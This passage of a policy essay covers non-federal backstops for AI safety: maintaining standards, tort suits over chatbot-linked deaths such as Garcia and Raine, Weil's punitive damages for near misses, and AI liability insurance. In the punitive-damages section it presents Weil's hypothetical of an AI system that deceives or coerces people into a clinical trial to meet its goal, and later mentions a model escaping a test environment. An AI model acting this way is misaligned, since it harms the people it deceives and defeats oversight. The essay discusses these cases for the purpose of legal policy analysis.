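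But this protects the published text better than the people who maintain it. A NIST expert who loses their job or is furloughed in a shutdown stops attending committee meetings. A working group whose members mostly work for three companies could stall if those companies reassign their engineers. Politics can also influence what a body works on without changing how it votes, as the Center's new mission shows.

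More funders would make the Center less dependent on annual appropriations. Other agencies can already pay it to run evaluations for them. IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a NIST Foundation to accept money from companies and charities. The companies the Center tests could then become its donors, but the foundation could reduce this risk by barring a company from paying for work on its own models.

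### Writing a standard that can be maintained

A technical standard can require an outcome, such as a model refusing at least 99% of dangerous requests in a named test, or a process, such as testing before every release. Outcome requirements are better where a good test exists, because buyers can use the results to compare products. But AI tests go out of date quickly, so the standard should put the process requirements in its main text and the tests and passing scores in an annex that a smaller group can revise every year.

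Revising a standard can cause trouble for anyone who already relies on it. In May 2024 NIST was about to publish a new version of SP 800-171, and the Pentagon's contract clause would have applied it to new contracts at once. The Pentagon used a class deviation to keep the old version in force. A standards body can avoid this problem by giving users a fixed period, perhaps a year, to adopt a new version.

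Copyright affects whether others can maintain a document after its publisher abandons it. NIST's publications are generally free of copyright in the United States, so if the agency withdrew its AI framework, a university or state could legally republish and revise it. ISO's documents are safer from American politics, but they are copyrighted, so if ISO dropped one, others would need its permission to continue it. A state that needs a free and permanent text should therefore start from NIST's work, while a company selling in many countries will probably prefer ISO's.

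Keeping a test usable takes more than a copy of its text, because someone has to run it and keep the questions secret. Private partners can do part of this work. In October 2026 the company Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the Center, to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale could keep updating DualChem if the Center closed. But Scale also sells services to AI developers, so it would be safer if a second organization without that conflict also held the benchmark.

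The backup should be ready before anyone needs it. Security teams around the world depend on CVE, the main public list of software flaws. In April 2025 its federal funding came within a day of running out, and there was no agreed successor. The government extended the contract, while members of CVE's board announced a foundation to take over the program.

A contract or state law that relies on a standard can name the successor in advance:

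> The developer will follow the version of the standard in force on the date of this agreement, and each later version from 12 months after its publication. If the publisher withdraws the standard or goes 24 months without reviewing it, the last version continues to apply. The body named below may then update it after 60 days of public comment.

The named body should agree to this role beforehand and have its own funding. All contracts should name the same body, or developers could face several versions of a standard meant to give them a single set of rules.

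## Using lawsuits over harm

A developer that ignores every technical standard may still have to defend that choice in court if its product injures someone. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation even if no AI statute exists. Judges developed most of it case by case, and they can apply it to chatbots as they did to cars.

### Why courts keep working

A president cannot order a grieving parent to drop a lawsuit. The parent's lawyers usually work for a share of any winnings, so no legislature has to fund the case. State courts, which hear most tort cases, stay open during a federal shutdown, and federal courts can operate for a while on fees and leftover money. During the 2025 shutdown, federal courts kept up normal paid operations until October 17, more than two weeks in, and then continued on a limited basis.

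Lawsuits can also uncover information. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a plaintiff can obtain a developer's internal emails, safety tests and chat logs. But most suits start only after someone has been hurt, and a settlement can keep the evidence secret.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a heart condition to double his medication, and he ends up in the hospital. To win a negligence case, he has to get through four steps:

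| Step | What he must show | How the developer might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer owed reasonable care to people like him | It had no special relationship with him |
| Breach | It took less care than a reasonable developer would | Its testing matched the rest of the industry's |
| Causation | Reasonable care would have prevented the injury, and the injury was foreseeable | He ignored a warning to ask his doctor |
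| Damages | He suffered a loss that the law compensates | His illness would have put him in the hospital anyway |

To decide breach, judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which skipping a precaution is careless if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a $2 million filter would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so a reasonable developer would install it. Published standards can help a jury decide which precautions were reasonable.

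Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. The defect can be in the design, the warnings or the manufacturing, though manufacturing defects seldom fit AI because users of a model normally all get the same one. In many states, the plaintiff must also show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests this could be difficult because developers can't trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming.

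But a plaintiff can point to a missing safeguard without explaining how the model works inside. Parents suing OpenAI alleged that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In California, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

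Strict liability generally applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". American courts have split on whether social media is a product. An EU directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and member countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law.

Causation is hardest to prove when another person does the harm. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from using a different defense, that the AI acted autonomously.

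Damages usually cover medical bills, lost earnings and suffering. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. Negligence law seldom compensates financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage, so a business that loses sales because a rogue model disrupts its supplier might recover nothing.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a "Game of Thrones" character. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) describes claims of strict liability and negligence.

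In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway ruled that the company owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk it could control. She treated the app as a product when considering Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not her complaints about the ideas it expressed. Conway also ruled that Google could be liable, both as the alleged supplier of a component and for aiding the startup.

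Character.AI's main defense was that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its chatbots write. As AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* explains, the company could cite many cases in which judges had dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over suicides. Conway wasn't prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls that clearly wrong, since speech means stringing words together. He also thinks the line between design and content is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He is probably right that higher courts will treat chatbot text as speech. But people can be liable for some speech, such as defamation, and a company can check a user's age without changing any idea its chatbot expresses. Goldman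 also argued that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, which greatly weakens his argument.

Companies may also cite Section 230 as a defense. This 1996 federal law protects online services from most lawsuits over content that other people provide. The defense suits a social network better than a chatbot, which composes its own answers. A developer would have a better argument if its chatbot had only repeated text from a web page.

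Garcia's case ended before a higher court could consider any of this. Conway refused to allow an early appeal. In January 2026 the companies disclosed settlements with confidential terms in five cases from four states, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Conway's ruling in the case is useful to other plaintiffs, but no other judge has to follow it.

### What can stop a lawsuit

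Many companies' terms of service require customers to settle disputes in private arbitration instead of court. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), a Texas mother who sued Character.AI in December 2024 says the company argued that her son had accepted its terms when he was 15. Those terms required arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports that Google and Character.AI's founders argued that parents had to arbitrate too, even though they hadn't signed anything.

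A.F. testified that the company threatened years of appeals if the family refused to arbitrate. That threat is realistic because, since *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), a federal trial judge who refuses to send a case to arbitration has to pause it while the company appeals. In October 2025, ten months after the suit began, a judge let one child's claims resume because an arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause didn't cover them (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025).

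The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 prevents states from banning arbitration clauses outright. But these clauses usually can't bind someone who never used the product, such as the victim of a shooting. A hospital or state agency that buys AI can also strike the arbitration clause and the liability cap from the contract before signing.

Judges often refuse to enforce a contract's cap on damages when a consumer is physically injured. They generally have to respect caps set by statute, and many states limit damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. Congress can also end a category of lawsuits. In 2005 it shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products and told courts to dismiss cases already under way. A federal AI law could do the same to claims against developers, or preempt those claims along with state AI statutes.

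### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Two allege defective design and two allege inadequate warnings, with one of each pair brought under negligence and the other under strict liability. The remaining three are unfair competition, wrongful death (for the family's own losses), and a survival action (for claims Adam could have brought if he had lived).

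In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*). By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. Four more suits were filed in October, and the group behind them expects them to join the rest (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). As far as public reports show, no jury has yet decided a case over a death linked to a chatbot.

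Grouping the cases lets families share evidence and legal costs, but it makes the first family wait for the rest. In April 2026, however, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, even though a state case over her death was already under way. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts may reach different conclusions about Soelberg's conversations with the chatbot.

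OpenAI could still avoid a verdict by settling the strongest cases. YouTube did this in June 2026, when it settled confidentially a month before a trial over social media harm (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*).

### What changed after people sued

AI companies have made several safety changes since these lawsuits began, but courts required very few of them:

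| Change | When | Did a court require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announced better safeguards for users in distress | August 26, 2025 | No; the Raines sued the same day |
| OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | No |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 | November 2025 | No |
| OpenAI kept an alleged stalker's account locked | April 2026 | Yes, until at least May 6, but OpenAI had already suspended it |
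| OpenAI gave the alleged victim's lawyers his chat logs | Due April 17, 2026 | Yes |

The last two rows come from an emergency order described in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The plaintiff said ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, she sued the next day, and the judge issued the order on April 13. The case shows that a court can act fast when the danger is immediate and the request is narrow.

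The lawsuits may still have contributed to the other changes. A company can fix a product after someone sues without damaging its defense much, because courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs as proof of earlier fault. But the FTC, state attorneys general and reporters were pressing the same companies in the same months, so the timing alone can't show which pressure led to the changes. The confidential settlements might also require changes that outsiders can't see.

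Families, like states, can make a safeguard last by getting it into a court order, so they should ask for a public settlement even if the company offers more money for their silence. Many families can't afford to turn down that money, which is one reason for a state attorney general to bring a parallel case.

### Whether liability makes companies more careful

The most thorough research concerns doctors, and much of it found no effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Michelle Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between the risk of a lawsuit and patients' survival, and five found limited evidence of one.

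In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used an unusual legal rule to isolate how the threat of lawsuits affects the care doctors provide. Active-duty soldiers can't sue over treatment at military hospitals, but their relatives can, and so can soldiers treated elsewhere. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

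Other researchers did find that liability protects patients. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) compared five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2006 with states that didn't. Preventable hospital errors gradually became more common after the caps. The slow rise may help explain why studies with short follow-up periods found no effect.

Liability can also backfire. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared states from 1981 to 2000 and found that limits on lawsuits were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. They suggest that liability raises the price of things that save lives, such as medicines. States that limit lawsuits may differ in other ways, so this estimate is less convincing than one based on the military rule.

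AI developers are more like manufacturers than doctors. A doctor's insurer usually pays the judgment and often charges careful and careless doctors similar premiums. But a large developer may pay much of a judgment itself, and it can change its product for every user at once. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) found that typical liability costs raised manufacturers' research spending relative to sales by 15%, while very high costs reduced innovation. This shows that manufacturers respond to liability, but it doesn't measure whether their products became safer.

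Lawsuits will probably make developers somewhat more careful about harms that have already led to claims, such as suicides. None of these studies provides much evidence about a disaster that has never happened.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. If an accident causes harm H with probability p each year, and the company can pay at most A, its expected liability is p multiplied by the smaller of H and A. For a company with $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident, the figures are:

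| Size of the harm | Expected harm per year | Expected liability per year | Share the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $5 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |

In the middle row, suppose the company could eliminate the risk by spending $20 million a year. The public would gain $50 million, but the company would save only $10 million in liability, so it would have no financial reason to do it. The $10 million figure assumes courts always hold the company responsible. If plaintiffs won only half the time, its expected liability would fall to $5 million.

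Pat Akey and Ian Appel found real companies behaving this way in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). A 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% compared with others, mainly because they invested less in controlling pollution.

Character.AI shows that the problem can arise long before a catastrophe. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, and it was bankrupt by October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Anyone who sues it now may find little money left. This is why Conway's ruling on Google mattered so much. If plaintiffs can sue a startup's wealthier suppliers, those suppliers have a reason to check how the startup uses their technology.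 Goldman worries that they would instead refuse to let other companies build on their models at all. Compulsory insurance is another way to make sure there is money to pay plaintiffs.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make companies pay for risking harms too large to compensate. He argues that a small accident can reveal that a developer was risking a much larger one. In a lawsuit over the small accident, the developer would pay compensation for it and punitive damages for the larger risk, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly.

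In Weil's example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some become ill. The victims can sue over their illness. But the developer also released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and that system could have caused more harm if it had been given a different goal.

In the example above, the company ignores $40 million of its $50 million in expected harm. If a revealing accident has a 2% chance each year, the award has to be $40 million divided by 0.02, or $2 billion, which a company with $10 billion can pay. If the yearly chance were below about 0.4%, the necessary award would again exceed everything the company has.

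Critics can object that a jury has no reliable way to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Even linking an accident to one model may be hard when a developer, a business customer and a user all influenced the result. Supporters can fairly reply that logs and internal tests would help, and that a rough estimate is better than treating the risk as zero. But a jury that put the risk ten times too high could bankrupt a careful company. Limiting these awards to accidents in which a system clearly acted against its instructions would reduce the danger of such errors but not remove it.

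Lawsuits are also slow. Garcia's took almost 15 months to settle without a trial, and the Raines still had no verdict more than a year after they sued. Weil's approach could influence companies before any verdict, because they would plan for the awards they expected. That works only if companies believe courts will make such awards, and no court has adopted the proposal. The proposal also does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a smaller accident first.

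Judges' reluctance may be the biggest obstacle. Most states require at least recklessness for punitive damages, and some cap them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for harming people outside the case. Supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But that potential harm was mainly to the person suing, not to the general public.

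Weil notes that legislatures could make some of these changes if judges won't. A state could drop the recklessness requirement and its own caps, but it couldn't remove the constitutional limit. Under that limit, if the victims in the example received $100 million in compensation, a court might cut the $2 billion award to $900 million. The company would then expect to pay about $18 million a year in punitive damages, raising its liability for the catastrophic risk from $10 million to $28 million. This is still well short of $50 million, but enough to make the $20 million safeguard worth buying.

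## Using insurance to set and price safety conditions

A developer that is sued may not have to pay anything for years. A liability insurer, which agrees to pay such claims, charges for the risk in advance and can require safety changes before it sells a policy. A president can't cancel that policy, and a government shutdown doesn't interrupt it. But the insurer can usually raise its price or decline to renew the policy at each annual renewal.

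### How an insurer oversees a company

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that issues refunds for online stores. Before covering the company, an insurer can ask for test results and hire specialists to attack the agent. It can make the policy conditional on a safeguard, such as human approval of large refunds, and exclude losses it doesn't want to cover. During the year it can check that the safeguard still works. If the agent causes a loss, the insurer investigates, and it may refuse to pay if the company broke the conditions. An insurer can therefore do all four jobs of oversight, although it does them to protect its own money.

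The price matters as much as the conditions. If the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, the insurer expects to pay an average of $100,000 a year in claims. The premium also has to cover staff, commissions and profit. Insurers typically aim to spend 40% to 60% of premiums on claims, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). At 60%, the premium would be about $167,000 a year.

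Now suppose a new control would halve the risk. How much the company saves by installing it depends on who would pay for the loss and what the insurer can see:

| The company's position | Yearly saving from the control |
|---|---|
| Uninsured, with enough money to pay $5 million | $50,000 |
| Uninsured, with only $1 million | $10,000 |
| Insured, with a premium that reflects the control | About $83,000 |
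| Insured, but the insurer can't tell whether the control works | Nothing |

In the third row, the company will install the control if it costs less than $83,000 a year. The last row is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. With a $500,000 deductible, the company in the last row would save only $5,000.

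Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. Car insurers have done this. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still.

### The spread of AI exclusions

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for an AI accident it had never priced. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

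| Form | What it removes from cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under policies for products and completed work |

The first two apply to commercial general liability policies, the basic cover most businesses buy. CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far that extends. The form's definition includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses. According to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, a company that used AI to investigate a workplace accident could lose its cover if the AI's mistake contributed to a later injury.

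Some insurers wrote broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley, for example, excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank report, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could leave a business without cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. That could hurt the plaintiff too, since no insurer would pay.

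More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states. These figures don't measure how many policies exclude AI, because one filing can apply to many policies or none. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected the exclusions' actual use to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. Many businesses may not notice the change. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, told insurance brokers in November that most of their clients hadn't checked.

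The retreat reflects insurers' worry about future losses rather than actual losses so far. In October the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

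Exclusions are a problem for oversight because an insurer that will never pay for an AI accident has no reason to inspect its customers' AI.

### New AI cover and the AIUC-1 standard

A few companies instead sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered AI performance guarantees since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the model does worse. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer for errors, hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) and regulatory violations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million. CFC, a London insurer, added AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

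These limits are far too low for a frontier developer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Smaller businesses also have trouble getting cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that buyers could not replace the excluded cover on the "admitted" market, where states review policies before insurers sell them. Buyers can look outside that market, but they usually have less protection there if the insurer fails.

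AIUC insures only companies certified under its AIUC-1 standard, and outside evaluators then test each company's AI agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Quarterly testing suits AI much better than insurers' traditional annual questionnaire because a model can change several times in a year.

The ElevenLabs policy shows that a company will accept regular testing in return for insurance, but not yet that the testing prevents harm, because AIUC hasn't published a record of claims. AIUC, Armilla and several similar startups are managing general agents: they design and sell policies, but other insurers pay the claims. An agent that earns a commission on each sale may care less about a bad risk than the insurer that pays for it. The insurer can correct this by tying the agent's pay to later claims.

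### Which AI risks insurers say they cover

The most detailed survey of this market is *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which maps 55 classes of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions as of May 2026. The threats range from hallucination to deepfake fraud. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents:

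| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Unclear, because the policy neither covers nor excludes the threat | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position found, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% |

Where the researchers found an insurer's position on a threat, it was "covered" 53% of the time. This figure overstates how much the market covers. The researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing said so, and they describe the result as an upper bound. The choice of products also raises the figure, because 14 of the 26 are specialist AI products, which sell far fewer policies than the six ordinary business lines in the sample.

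The survey is more useful for showing which risks insurers want to cover. Eight products cover hallucination and nine cover copyright and similar claims, but none covers employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. Insurers seem to prefer risks that are easy to define over common ones. A companion study by the same group compared this coverage with 3,054 real incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, which caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

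No insurance product covers the combined losses if a widely used model fails at thousands of companies at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new problem for insurers, because the others resemble risks that insurers already know how to handle or refuse.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout's 2025 paper gives the most careful account of when insurance reduces harm. Trout works for AIUC, which would profit from wider use of AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

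Insurance can improve safety only where companies would otherwise take too little care. If a product mostly endangers its buyers, they may shop for a safer one, which leaves less for an insurer to improve. Insurance can help most with rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. A company may not have enough money to pay for such an accident, and a founder who has never seen one may underestimate the risk. Frontier AI developers also have less reason to invest in safety because competitors can copy their safety research and would share the damage to the industry's reputation if one of them caused a disaster.

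Second, the insurer has to do more good through oversight than it does harm through moral hazard. Trout finds that this is more likely when:

- the insurer has a few large customers, which justifies the cost of inspecting each one
- it specializes in one industry, or its customers own it (a mutual insurer)
- it faces little competition, so rivals can't undercut it after it has paid for safety research
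- the law makes clear who is liable, ideally without requiring proof of carelessness.

The last condition matters because an insurer can cut its costs by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame for them. Clear liability makes the second option less attractive.

Studies of pollution insurance roughly fit this account. Insurance against large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced them. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution had a weak effect or made the pollution worse.

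### Boilers, cyberattacks and nuclear power

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. Its inspectors could see cracks and corrosion, and the technology changed slowly enough for them to learn what caused explosions. But nobody had to buy a policy. In the early 1900s the United States still had hundreds of boiler explosions a year, and one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts passed a boiler law two years later, engineers published a national code in 1915, and other states adopted it. Explosions then became much rarer. Better materials also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurers. Many states still accept insurers' inspections today. The Hartford company, now owned by Munich Re, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses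 in March 2026.

Cyber insurance grew without a law requiring it, and it has been profitable. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet claims amounted to only 32% of American cyber premiums that year. Cyber insurance has a much weaker record on safety. Two critics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, found in a 2025 study discussed by CSIS that insurers competed on price and seldom enforced strict security requirements. Insurers also paid ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. After a breach, lawyers hired by insurers sometimes kept investigators' findings from the customer so that the findings couldn't be used as evidence of negligence.

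Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have largely agreed to require basic protections, such as a second login step. This is progress, but it took more than twenty years. Trout also credits laws that made breaches harder to hide by requiring companies to disclose them.

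Nuclear power is the most encouraging case, and the one that depended most on legislation. Power companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, directed claims to them and committed federal money to losses that private insurance couldn't pay. Insurers then formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges riskier ones more. Its ratings correlate with those of the federal regulator.

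The insurers also estimated the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The government's main report had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is the best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data.

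Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit, but federal inspectors also work at every plant, and the operators set up their own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so nobody can separate the effects. The pool has also protected itself by keeping its maximum cover low. Adjusted for inflation, that maximum has barely grown since 1957.

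| Industry | Did it become safer? | What the law had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes, but mainly after states adopted safety codes | Reach owners who had no insurance |
| Cyber | Little clear evidence | Make companies disclose breaches |
| Nuclear power | Yes, alongside strict federal regulation | Require cover, assign liability and pay for the largest losses |

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has a few large developers and the potential for enormous accidents. But it changes as fast as cyber risk, and developers know far more about it than insurers do. Without a law, AI insurance will probably develop much as cyber insurance did, with profitable policies and uneven safety requirements.

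### Should the law require AI developers to buy insurance?

Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, also wants frontier developers to carry liability insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he presents this as an improvement on plans for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would certify developers under a government license. A developer would usually choose and pay its own certifier, so the certifier would have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. An insurer that was lenient with a dangerous developer would have to pay if that developer caused an accident.

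Under this plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough money to pay claims. Insurers, rather than the government, would judge whether a model was safe, perhaps by hiring the same experts a certifier would use, and they could demand changes as a condition of cover. A policy would cover the whole company for a year, with a new assessment if the company did something much riskier, such as releasing a model's weights.

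Weil is right about the incentive. The harder question is whether insurers could do the job, and there are four main reasons for doubt.

**There is little data on losses.** Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and reactors before any had failed, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear. Developers would then have a reason to make their models easier to evaluate. Trout adds that testing an AI model to failure is much cheaper than testing a reactor to failure. But Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one. If they couldn't, premiums would depend on things like a company's size. Trout thinks even this would help, because it would make rapid expansion more expensive. It might, but a developer that halved its risk would still pay the same premium, as in the last row of the first table.

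**One failure could hit many customers at once.** Suppose an insurer sells the $167,000 policy from the earlier example to 1,000 companies. Each year it collects $167 million and expects 20 claims, worth $100 million. If the accidents are independent, claims will exceed premiums in well under 1% of years. But if all 1,000 companies rely on the same model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer faces a 2% yearly chance of owing $5 billion, equal to 30 years of premiums. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but few insurers could survive a year with $5 billion in claims.

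**The largest developers could insure themselves.** Google, Microsoft and Meta already own captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive would satisfy a loosely written insurance requirement without involving an independent party. Trout therefore proposes barring captives owned by a single company.

**Insurers could refuse to sell.** They did so after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a federal program to share future terrorism losses. Weil says that if a developer can't afford its premium, the system is working. That holds when the premium reflects the risk, but if no insurer will sell a policy at any price, requiring insurance amounts to a ban.

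The size of the requirement therefore matters a great deal. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. They probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. But low limits would do little to help when developers can't pay for the harm they cause. For the company with $10 billion in the earlier example, a $300 million policy would add only 3% to what victims could collect, so its main benefit would be the inspections.

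Trout wants at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, which ordinary insurers won't provide. Trout's preferred solution is a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and the fallback is a pool that insurers are forced to join. A mutual could borrow its members' engineers, and each member would have a reason to be strict with the others because it would help pay for their accidents. But a mutual would also put the industry back in charge of judging itself, which Weil's plan is meant to avoid. An outside majority on the mutual's board would reduce that problem.

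Neither plan covers the worst cases. Weil accepts that no private insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so premiums wouldn't reflect such risks. Weil would keep public oversight for these risks and make all frontier developers share the cost if one of them caused a catastrophe. The plan also relies on measures against moderate harms, such as better containment during testing, to help prevent extreme ones. They seem likely to do so when the danger is a model escaping a test environment, but less likely when it is a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

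Compulsory insurance with a limit near what insurers already offer would still be better than relying only on auditors whom developers choose, because insurers would have some of their own money at risk when they checked a developer's safety. The limit could rise as they gained experience. Weil suggested adding this requirement to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that succeeded the Obernolte-Trahan draft. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it by early January.

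### What needs a new law, and what doesn't

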